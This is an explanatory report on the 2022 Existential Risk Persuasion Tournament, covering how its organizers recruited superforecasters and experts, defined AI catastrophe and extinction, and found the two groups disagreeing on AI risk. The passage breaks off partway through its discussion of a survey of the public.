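# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: How It Was Run and What It Found on AI Risk

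## What the tournament was and why it was held

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances that threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) would kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by dates as late as 2100. They forecast alone, argued in teams and forecast again, and they could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast. About half of them were superforecasters, people who had proved unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. The rest were experts, most of them specialists in one of the threats.

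The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the XPT and published its results. The institute's leaders are Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago; Josh Rosenberg; and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied the accuracy of forecasts for some forty years. In the XPT, a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, from all causes. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%.

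The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

All of these numbers reflect what people thought in October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

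A median is the middle forecast of a group, with half the members above it and half below. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 1%, while the average is above 9%, almost entirely because of one person. Medians are useful for rare events because honest forecasts can differ a thousandfold, and a single extreme answer has little effect on the median. But the median also hides the 40% forecast, and a reader may want to know about a worried minority. The margins of error around a median can also mislead. A commenter on the 2023 announcement found them oddly narrow, with upper bounds only two to five times the lower ones. Another explained that they show how precisely the sample estimates the median, not how unsure each forecaster was.

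### Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Numerical forecasts matter because ordinary political predictions are so hard to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or of 0.9, depending on the context.

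For his first large study, published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. That study had no winners or prizes, but in 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, began funding five university teams to compete at predicting world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won every year until the program ended in 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the questions, from September 2011: who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?

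At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up for two years in a row. Colleagues had warned that it should slip back towards the average the following year, because anyone who tops a table of thousands has probably been lucky as well as good. In the second year, five teams of twelve superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

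That is good evidence of skill, but the chosen forecasters also received a flattering title and better teammates. Tetlock and colleagues did not settle how well the same people would have done without the title.

A more serious limit of the record is its short time range. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that events in the IARPA program typically resolved within 12 months. They had to, because the sponsor wanted to check the forecasts while the program was still running. Superforecasters have therefore shown that they can judge whether a leader will fall or a price will rise over the next year or so, but whether this ability helps with forecasts for 2100 is unknown. Experts have no long-range record either. Tetlock's 2005 study covered forecasts up to five years ahead, and accuracy fell fastest among theory-driven experts forecasting in their own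 fields. Neither group in the XPT had proven accuracy on the questions that mattered most, which is a fair reason for having invited both.

### What people had to go on before

Karger dates the project to the summer of 2021, when he and Tetlock applied for a grant. The COVID-19 pandemic had drawn attention to one kind of catastrophe, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many informed people thought about such risks and found none. Karger describes what existed instead in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

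The best-known numbers came from a table of personal estimates that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Many people cited the table. Karger thought it was a good survey, but Ord could not be a specialist in every field it covered, and nobody knew whether other experts would give similar estimates. Karger also found a poll from a conference where people had written down their forecasts very quickly, along with scattered reports that each gave a single view. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, had once looked for published estimates of the risk of nuclear war and found perhaps a handful.

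These estimates could not be compared with one another, either, because they measured different things. Karger says that definitions of AI risk in the literature ranged from people being annoyed by AI to AI causing human extinction. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive but humanity permanently loses its prospects, so it can't be compared directly with an XPT median for extinction. The organizers spent about six months writing definitions, some of them pages long, so that people who gave different numbers would be disagreeing about the same event.

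### What the organizers hoped to get

The simplest aim was to produce what Karger calls a "reference set of probabilities". Officials and legislators who debate these risks already assume they are large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. Published forecasts let people say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and explain why. Karger's model for this is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

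Other researchers have used the XPT in this way. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy (2023) needed a probability that biology would go badly wrong and treated the XPT's forecasts as the "gold standard". Clancy cautioned that this does not make them correct and that the two groups disagreed substantially. Such caveats are easily lost when an estimate is widely repeated, as Ord's was.

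The organizers also wanted to know whether informed people who disagree can persuade one another. They expected deliberation and argument to lead forecasters to update on each other's views, according to FRI's later post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Earlier work gave some support for this expectation. Tetlock and colleagues had argued in 2014 that tournaments make partisans more circumspect, because forecasters who expect to be proved wrong in public start to look for flaws in their own case. But this motive, the best understood one for persuasion, was weak in the XPT because participants who gave probabilities for 2100 did not face the prospect of being proved wrong in public.

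The organizers also wanted to see whether accuracy on short-term questions was related to beliefs about long-term ones, so they asked for forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100. If the people who were most accurate on the early questions also tended to give low estimates of extinction risk, or high ones, that would be some reason to give their estimates more weight.

The inference holds only if skill carries over from short-run forecasts, such as an AI test score, to forecasts of human extinction, which nobody has shown. It also requires the two sides to expect different things in the near term. *Input sought on next steps* concedes that if worried and unworried people make the same predictions for 2030, what happens by then cannot show who is right about 2100. This was a serious problem for AI, because the forecasters most and least concerned about it agreed surprisingly closely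 on 45 shorter-run indicators.

### The plan of March 2022

Three months before the XPT began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) listed ten challenges for a tournament of this kind. Not all of them influenced the XPT, but those that did explain much of its design.

Karger and colleagues began with a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Organizers can properly score a question about next year, but it may have little to do with extinction, and the answer to a question about extinction itself comes too late to help anyone. They therefore asked both kinds, and paired each distant question with a request to predict what other skilled forecasters would say, a method they call reciprocal scoring. Organizers can score that prediction within days. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the teams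 may share a mistake.

The persuasion half of the XPT came from a worry about bare numbers, which give a policymaker little to act on. The plan was for teams to offer each other explanations and earn credit when these improved the other side's forecasts. For a reader who starts at probability $p$ and shifts by $\Delta$ after reading an explanation, with $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the credit is

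$$(p-y)^2-(p+\Delta-y)^2,$$

averaged over all readers. This is the drop in the reader's Brier score. An explanation that moves someone from 30% to 40% on an event that then happens earns 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. Had the event not happened, the same explanation would have lost 0.07. Eloquence that leads people astray therefore costs its author. The catch is $y$: for a question about 2100 nobody will know it for decades, and the formula can reward only explanations of short-run forecasts.

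When discussing whom to recruit, the three planners said openly that they expected superforecasters to predict better than specialists, whom they thought more prone to false alarms that fitted their theories. They gave mixed teams an even chance of beating teams made up of only one group. Their expectation matters when judging the XPT, as does the fact that one of them had helped discover superforecasters.

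Very small probabilities were also hard to elicit and score. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about eliciting forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. People's estimates are unstable near zero, and the Brier score gives forecasts of 0.1% and 1% almost the same score whether or not the event happens, even though one is ten times the other. The planners recommended a logarithmic score, which separates the two much more sharply if the event occurs.

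They rejected a more radical proposal to punish underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates. The argument for it is that missing a real threat is by far the worse error. They replied that such a rule would reward people for reporting something other than what they believe, and that policymakers can add their own caution to honest forecasts afterwards. This seems right for a study meant to find out what people think.

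They also planned to hold the results up against outside benchmarks, and named Ord's estimates as one.

When planning the tournament, Karger and colleagues expected accuracy to fall towards chance as the horizon lengthened from 2 to 10 to 50 years. They measured accuracy as the improvement over an uninformed guess. Their rough model multiplied short-run accuracy by $d^{\sqrt{t}}$, where $t$ is the number of years to the outcome. They guessed that $d$ would be 0.75 if accuracy fades fast and 0.9 if it fades slowly. They drew the curves only as far as 50 years. If the curves are extended 78 years, to 2100, about 8% of short-run accuracy remains on the fast curve and about 39% on the slow one.

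They justified going ahead by arguing that decision-makers can manage with shorter-run forecasts if they adjust as new evidence arrives. They put the most useful range at 5 to 10 years on the fast curve and 20 to 40 on the slow one. The XPT's best-known forecasts are for 2100, well beyond both ranges.

### How the results came out

FRI released its working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament*, on 10 July 2023 and revised it that August. The paper is about 750 pages long, and Karger thinks of it as a reference work and advises against reading it from end to end. The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public reviews of research, published evaluations of the paper in July 2024.

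Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. In its 18 pages, they call the XPT a "hybrid persuasion-forecasting tournament" and focus on the failure of either side to persuade the other. The Unjournal's staff later used an AI model to compare the two versions. This light check suggested that the published article had not addressed several of the reviewers' larger requests, including one for more statistical inference. Readers who want the full data and the participants' arguments will need the long version.

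By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, though the planners had expected the superforecasters to do better. Both groups had underestimated the progress of AI, the superforecasters by more, according to FRI's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, despite hopes of finding a link. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

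## Recruiting the forecasters and deciding who counts as an expert

The organizers recruited superforecasters and experts in different ways. Earlier tournaments had already identified the superforecasters, so the organizers could approach them directly. There was no list of experts on human extinction, so the organizers had to advertise for them and then decide which applicants counted as experts.

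### The public call

Phil Tetlock's research team began recruiting in the spring of 2022, when the tournament still had a working title. People could first leave an email address on a short web form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and wait for details. The public call followed, with a deadline of 13 May. The team wanted people who had studied existential risks, formally or on their own, and encouraged anyone unsure of qualifying to apply anyway. Participants needed at least three hours a week free for 12 to 16 weeks and would earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how much they took part and how accurate they were.

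Three hours a week for that long comes to 36 to 48 hours, so the lowest payment works out to about $42 to $56 an hour. That is good pay for a graduate student but not much for a senior researcher at an AI company. Careful participants earned less per hour because the work took longer than they had expected. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics.

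Applicants also filled in a survey about their views on existential risk. Ten of those who completed it would win $2,000 each, and accurate answers to some of its forecasting questions improved their chances. The prize gave busy people a reason to apply and to answer carefully. A similar survey would be useful in future studies because it records every applicant's views before selection, so the organizers can check whether the people they turned away, or those who later quit, were more or less worried than the rest.

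To reach experts, the team wrote to organizations working on existential risk, university departments, and university and company research labs. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organizers had also asked their professional contacts to pass on the invitation. The call appeared on the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of whom see AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, endorsed the project in the call. These were sensible places to look for people who had thought about extinction and would spend their free time on it, but worry about AI was also common there.

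### Sorting the applicants

More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts independently assigned applicants to fields based on their publications and work history. When the analysts disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. The organizers offered places to the applicants with the most expertise, and 80 experts took part.

For each question, FRI separates experts in that question's own field ("domain experts") from experts in other fields and from people who study long-run risks to humanity in general. The label therefore changes with the question. On a question about AI, the 80 experts divide like this:

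| Field | Experts | Role on an AI question |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32 | Domain experts |
| Long-run risks in general | 15 | General existential-risk experts |
| Biological risks | 12 | Non-domain experts |
| Nuclear weapons | 12 | Non-domain experts |
| Climate | 9 | Non-domain experts |

On a question about nuclear war, the 12 nuclear specialists count as domain experts, but the 32 AI specialists do not. One participant, who had joined as a biology expert, disagreed with the superforecasters about biological catastrophes but had little to add on AI, so went along with everyone else's predictions. If FRI had pooled all the experts' AI forecasts, it would have counted this participant's forecast as an independent expert opinion.

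No single field covers extinction from all causes together, so FRI pools the experts from different fields for that question. The median expert's forecast of 6% therefore depends partly on the mix of people the organizers chose. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they had recruited experts on each topic roughly in proportion to the number of questions about it. AI had the most questions, so AI specialists made up 40% of the expert group. With equal numbers from each field, the median could have been different even if everyone's views were the same.

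The word "expert" also covers both knowledge of AI and knowledge of how it might cause human extinction. Some participants had published widely on AI and worked at leading labs, which qualified them to judge how fast the technology was moving but didn't mean they had spent much time on how it might kill everyone. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours (about five weeks of full-time work) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

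The superforecasters were not all laypeople either. One wrote after the tournament that they had a doctorate in machine learning and that the organizers had put them in the superforecaster group. In that case, at least, the organizers gave a forecasting record more weight than academic credentials. Comparing the two groups' medians therefore doesn't cleanly test knowledge against forecasting skill.

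Using two independent analysts was a good choice, since applicants who label themselves have an incentive to claim expertise. But outsiders can't easily check the result. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether there was any information about the experts beyond one paragraph and a footnote in the 750-page paper. The paragraph and footnote leave out how often the analysts disagreed and how strong a record had to be to qualify, which the reader would need to know to judge the sorting.

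### How many took part, and how many finished

FRI's paper reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but several of the institute's forum posts reverse the numbers. The paper's figures are correct, since one of FRI's tables of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 given in the posts.

The dropout rates also support a count of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put dropout at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Of the 111 people who completed all four stages, 72 were superforecasters and 39 were experts, according to a footnote in the journal article quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the AI-written comparison of the article with the working paper. With those group sizes, 17 of the 89 superforecasters (19%) and 41 of the 80 experts (51%) dropped out, which matches the commenter's figures. If the group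 sizes were swapped, the rates would be 10% and 56%. Overall, 58 of 169 people did not finish, which matches the 34% in the working paper.

"Dropouts" here are participants who did not complete every stage. Some of them still answered FRI's postmortem survey after the tournament, which drew responses from 78 superforecasters, six more than finished all four stages. FRI also included dropouts' forecasts in the analyses where they were relevant, so the published medians do not come only from people who finished.

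Even so, losing half of one group and a fifth of the other is a serious problem. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described how their effort had faded. One said that reading up on an unfamiliar field took a lot of time and that teammates' notes often looked hastily written. Feedback usually took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details of their own forecast. They never formed a connection with their team, which was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. This participant suggested teams of three to five, with experts working only on questions they knew something about. Another participant also found the tournament a drag at times but kept going because they felt committed, believed in forecasting and wanted the money.

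These complaints apply to both groups, so they do not explain why experts left so much more often. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said experts left because they lacked the time to take part in as much detail as the organizers would have liked. Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but was not too worried about the overall forecasts, because people had given independent forecasts at the start, those who stayed hardly changed theirs, and those who left probably would not have changed theirs much either.

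The first two points are facts about the data, while the third is a plausible guess about people who had already left. If the guess is right, the final medians are close to what a full group would have given. Because of this experience, FRI surveyed 100 experts for a later study of nuclear risk instead of asking them to spend four months on a website.

Reviewers for The Unjournal asked whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether Karger and his coauthors had done enough about bias from dropout. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal article added no formal analysis of dropout and discussed it less than the working paper had. Karger and his coauthors had not replied to the reviewers in writing.

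### Which way the sample leans

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. If everyone answered, that is roughly 34 experts and 8 superforecasters. Attendance is a crude measure of involvement in the movement, because it doesn't distinguish people who went once out of curiosity from longtime members, and it misses committed followers who never went. The 42% also covers experts in every field, so the share among AI experts could be higher or lower.

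Critics of the XPT argue that this overlap pushes the experts' estimates up. People often start studying a danger because it already frightens them, and a call for participants that circulates among such people will recruit more of them. This is a reasonable objection to treating the AI experts' 3% as the view of AI researchers in general, but a weaker one to the forecasts themselves, because someone who examines the arguments and finds them convincing may well join a movement that takes them seriously. Excluding everyone like that would leave a group selected for not being convinced.

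An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, said that most of the experts already held considered views on these topics. That makes them less likely to have given careless numbers, but it also means many arrived with positions to defend.

Selection could also have had the opposite effect and lowered the experts' median, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the problem to spend a summer forecasting it. This is conjecture, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that the effect was large, since 44% of the experts who took part in the XPT had spent more than 200 hours on such work.

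Superforecasters who thought the subject silly could also turn down the invitation. If many did, those who took part were more worried than superforecasters as a whole, and the true gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than the measured one. One participant's account shows how such a tournament can lose skeptics. The participant, who was neither a superforecaster nor an academic, had applied after seeing the tournament on a blog. They put a lot of thought into the first round but grew tired of rewording the same general doubt for some 60 questions. They asked to withdraw after the exercise came to feel like a push poll, a survey designed to sway the people who answer it.

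A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that who chose to sign up could explain both the dropout rates and part of the disagreement about AI. Joining another tournament is normal for a superforecaster but rather odd for an academic, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity within the century. On this theory, many experts quit because they later had second thoughts about joining.

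The high dropout rate fits the theory, but it fits Karger's simpler explanation, that experts have other work to do, just as well. The commenter proposed two ways to test the theory. One was to give every participant a personality test and see whether openness goes with higher estimates of AI risk. The other was to add a third group, such as professors and doctoral students in unrelated fields, whose time is about as valuable as the experts' and for whom joining would be just as odd. If that group also gave high estimates, the kind of person who volunteers would seem to matter more than expertise.

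The way superforecasters earned their title may have introduced a bias. Earlier tournaments ranked people by Brier score, which only slightly penalizes a forecaster for treating unlikely events as impossible. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecaster who answers 0% has an expected score of 0.10, where lower is better, against 0.09 for one who answers 10%. Over ten independent questions of this kind, there is a 35% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who always answered 0% scores better. Some people may therefore have become superforecasters partly because the events they dismissed happened not to occur. One critic who had managed a superforecaster in the Good Judgment Project remembered that person often giving 0% to realistic possibilities. A single example can't show how common the habit was, but it would matter a great deal on questions about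 extinction.

Nobody has measured how large any of these effects were, and they do not all work in the same direction. FRI acknowledges in an appendix to the paper that the people who signed up cannot be taken to represent all the experts in their fields. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were "in many ways a convenience sample" of people interested in a four-month project. The AI experts' median is best read as the view of 32 qualified volunteers, many of whom had probably worried about AI risk before they applied.

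### Complaints about the labels

After FRI published the results, some participants said in online discussions that the organizers had been lax about who counted as a superforecaster. One, who believed they had been placed in that group, said they were "really not" a superforecaster. One of their teammates believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant had seen so many careless answers that they doubted the selection had been strict. Some forecasters gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

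This is weak evidence that the organizers mislabeled superforecasters. The person who rejected the title was unsure which group they had been in, and may have been among the experts. People with excellent records can also give careless answers, especially three months into a long project. Others remembered their teams more favorably, and one said that several teammates had written detailed, well-supported explanations and that most of the rest had made an acceptable effort.

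The complaint is more convincing about the experts. A software engineer who had no forecasting experience, and who had also found the tournament through a blog, was surprised to get in. They were certainly not a superforecaster, so they concluded that the organizers must have classed them as an expert, but they could not see why. They had worked with machine-learning systems for years but did not consider themselves a specialist in risks to humanity. This account deserves some weight because people know their own work history, even though it concerns only one of the 80 experts.

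Karger has responded to the broader criticism that participants did not engage seriously. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that he followed the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He also argued that critics can always say a study's participants should have spent longer on it, and that the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of these risks.

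That is a fair defense of the effort people made, but it does not show whether the labels were right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could settle much of the matter by publishing, without names, the tournament and year in which each superforecaster earned the title. Mislabeling would also affect how to read the near-tie in short-run accuracy that FRI found, because counting ordinary forecasters as superforecasters could hide a real difference.

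## Writing the questions and choosing how people answer

The organizers spent six months on definitions. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that participants got three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The organizers thought less about the format of the answers, which a survey of the public suggests matters a great deal. When FRI changed the format and added some examples, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand.

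### What counts as catastrophe or extinction

Participants forecast whether AI would cause human extinction or a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, quotes the extinction question as whether AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

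Both thresholds are extreme. About 8 billion people were alive in 2022, so a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, well above the combined population of the United States and Russia (about 480 million). For extinction, AI would have to kill all but about one in every 1.6 million people. An article in Scientific American points out that a pathogen with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 survivors, 160 times the XPT's limit.

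The low threshold affected what people argued about. One team noted that tribes with no outside contact number about 10,000 people, twice the threshold. To cause extinction under this definition, an AI system would therefore have to hunt down people who pose no threat to it. Someone could expect AI to wreck civilization and still give a very low probability that it would cause human extinction.

Ord's well-known estimates concern a different outcome. Hadshar quotes Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and calls it strictly broader than the XPT's. Some borderline cases show how the definitions differ:

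| What AI does | AI catastrophe (XPT) | AI extinction (XPT) | Existential catastrophe (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 15% of humanity in two years, after which civilization recovers | Yes | No | No |
| Kills all but 50,000 people within five years | Yes | No | Only if the survivors can never recover |
| Kills all but 4,000 people within five years, and their descendants rebuild | Yes | Yes | No |
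| Takes permanent control of the world but leaves most people alive | No | No | Yes, if humanity loses its prospects |
| Kills just under 10% of humanity every five years until 2100 | No | No | Only if humanity can never recover |

The case of the 4,000 survivors is an exception to Hadshar's claim that Ord's definition is "strictly broader" than the XPT's. The Scientific American article suggests that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. That would still count as extinction under the XPT's definition, even though humanity had kept its potential. This is too unlikely to matter much when comparing Ord's numbers with the XPT's.

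The takeover that leaves most people alive matters far more, because many people who worry about AI worry mainly about losing control of it. Someone who agreed with Ord about everything should still give a lower number for AI extinction by 2100 than his 10%, partly because his figure includes such takeovers and partly because it runs to 2120. In a follow-up study, FRI used a wider definition that included an unrecoverable collapse, with a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million for at least a million years. One critic replied that even this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI, because AI could take over without shrinking the economy or the population that far.

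An advantage of the XPT's narrower definitions is that people can count survivors more easily than they can judge humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and finds the notion "not completely clear". One choice is whether to go by what eventually happens or by how humanity's prospects look at the time. Suppose 50,000 people survive a collapse and their descendants rebuild after a thousand years. There was no existential catastrophe if we go by the outcome, but there may have been one if we go by the survivors' chances on the day after the collapse. This ambiguity would give tournament participants one more thing to disagree about.

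The five-year window leaves a gap of its own. If AI killed just under 10% of people in every five-year period from 2022 to 2100, the share left at the end, ignoring births and other deaths, would be about

$$0.9^{78/5} \approx 0.19.$$

Four-fifths of humanity would be gone without the deaths meeting the definition of an AI catastrophe. Few people expect such a steady decline, but anyone reusing the definition could cover this case by adding a threshold for total deaths by 2100.

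### When AI is only part of the cause

Suppose a terrorist group releases a virus that an AI system designed, and a billion people die. The deaths pass the threshold for a catastrophe, but people chose to cause them. The extinction question's wording requires AI to "cause" the outcome, but not to have intended it or acted without human help. On a plain reading, the attack counts if the group could not have made the virus without AI. It is less clear whether it counts if AI only sped up work that the group's own biologists could have done.

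Some teams took a broad view of what counts as caused by AI. One traced part of the risk to people using AI in areas that are already dangerous, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens. A member of another team thought armed forces would bring AI into their strategic planning without understanding it, which could lead to nuclear war. A forecaster who expected the same future as these teams but counted only AI systems acting on their own would have given a lower number. The medians don't show how many people took each view.

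The AI-designed virus also meets the definition in the XPT's question about genetically engineered pathogens, which Clancy (2024) quotes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Adding up the risks from different causes would therefore count some disasters twice. The organizers asked about total risk separately. Double counting should make the sum larger than the total, yet superforecasters' median for total extinction risk was 1%, about twice the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters. Medians don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. But we would also expect this gap if many people use 1% as a convenient way of saying "small".

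Comparisons between AI and pathogens are also limited because the organizers left the worst pathogen outcomes out of the main tournament. They did so because FRI's funders worried about information hazards, meaning ideas that could help someone do harm. The pathogen question that Clancy quotes has a threshold of 1% of humanity. Participants forecast the 10% threshold and extinction only once, in the postmortem survey, without the months of discussion they had about AI.

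A difference in wording also makes one result from the postmortem survey harder to interpret. Hadshar reports that superforecasters raised their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would arrive by 2070. The tournament question named AI as the cause and set the limit of 5,000 survivors. The postmortem question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" given AGI and specified neither. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AGI, was also 1%. Respondents probably had AI in mind, since the question was about AGI, but part of the increase could come from the change in wording.

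### The other questions

Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each participant also got a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions. Participants could answer more, and some answered all 45. The organizers chose topics for the shorter-run questions that might be early signs of the long-run risks, such as progress in AI and the future of democracy.

Published figures can settle some of these questions, such as how much a developer will spend on the largest AI training run, but others need a judge. For the question of when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers, the organizers required AI to do most of the writing with minimal human input, and provided for a panel to decide if necessary. Another question depended on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. This makes the outcome easy to check, but forecasters have to predict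 Bostrom's standards as well as the progress of AI.

Clancy counted 59 questions in the XPT, while FRI counted 172 in its later scoring report because it treated each part of a question separately. For example, AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 is one question in Clancy's count and three in FRI's. The 59 questions have just under three parts each on average.

Even 59 questions were a lot to cover. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that the organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. This person would rather have spent the time on a few major disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Assigning questions at random was a sensible way to cover many topics without making everyone answer everything, but it left too few early forecasts on each short-run question. Karger called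 this a flaw because FRI couldn't measure whether the two groups had moved closer together on those questions. A future tournament could give everyone the same ten short-run questions at the start and again at the end.

The answer forms seem to have accepted mistakes, such as probabilities that were higher for an event happening by 2030 than by 2050. One participant also remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people were still to be born, perhaps because the forecaster was thinking in billions. Software could catch both errors by repeating each answer in words and rejecting probabilities that fall as the deadline moves later.

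### Earlier estimates in the background text

Participants could read background material on each question, including other people's forecasts. This gave everyone the same starting information but risked anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, said the material mentioned Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They suspected that many people took these to be the pessimists' view and didn't want to seem even crazier by going higher.

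One reader of the results worried about the opposite effect, that the earlier estimates listed in the AI material had kept the experts close to 5%. The reader counted seven estimates, of which four were exactly 5% and the others were 10%, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. The reader thought superforecasters were better at resisting the list's influence.

The AI experts' first median was 6%, which fits this suspicion, but the superforecasters had the same material and their first median was 0.5%. Anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more than the superforecasters. Many experts had probably seen the estimates before they joined, and Karger recalled some saying in arguments that they had based their forecasts on Ord's book. It is reasonable to give weight to an author one trusts, but if many people do so, their forecasts contain less independent information than one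 would expect from the number of forecasters. Experts who used Ord's number should also have lowered it first, since it covers more than extinction.

Some participants borrowed a method as well as a number. Carlsmith had divided the path to an AI disaster by 2070 into steps and multiplied their probabilities. The first four, as Hadshar lists them, were:

- 65% that people will be able to build the relevant kind of advanced AI at a reasonable cost
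- 80% that there will be strong incentives to do so
- 40% that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do
- 65% that some of the systems in use will seek power and cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars

Together these come to about 14%, and further steps reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 5%. One participant thought that roughly an eighth of their group had copied this approach and put in their own numbers. They also suspected that it tends to produce answers near 5% regardless of the evidence, because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a probability close to 50%, and four steps at 50% each multiply to about 6%.

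The organizers could have measured the effect of the background text by showing the earlier estimates to a random half of participants. They could also have withheld the estimates until everyone had given a first forecast.

### The survey of the public

FRI ran an experiment with members of the public on how it asked for probabilities. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them the same questions about existential risk. Their median forecast was 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger's first reaction was to wonder whether the tournament had taught FRI anything it couldn't have learned from random people online.

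Other surveys of the public have produced quite different numbers. In a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, US respondents gave a median probability of around 15% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, though the most common answer was about 1%.

Karger and colleagues then went back to their own respondents and asked them to estimate the chances of ten events with known probabilities. These included getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

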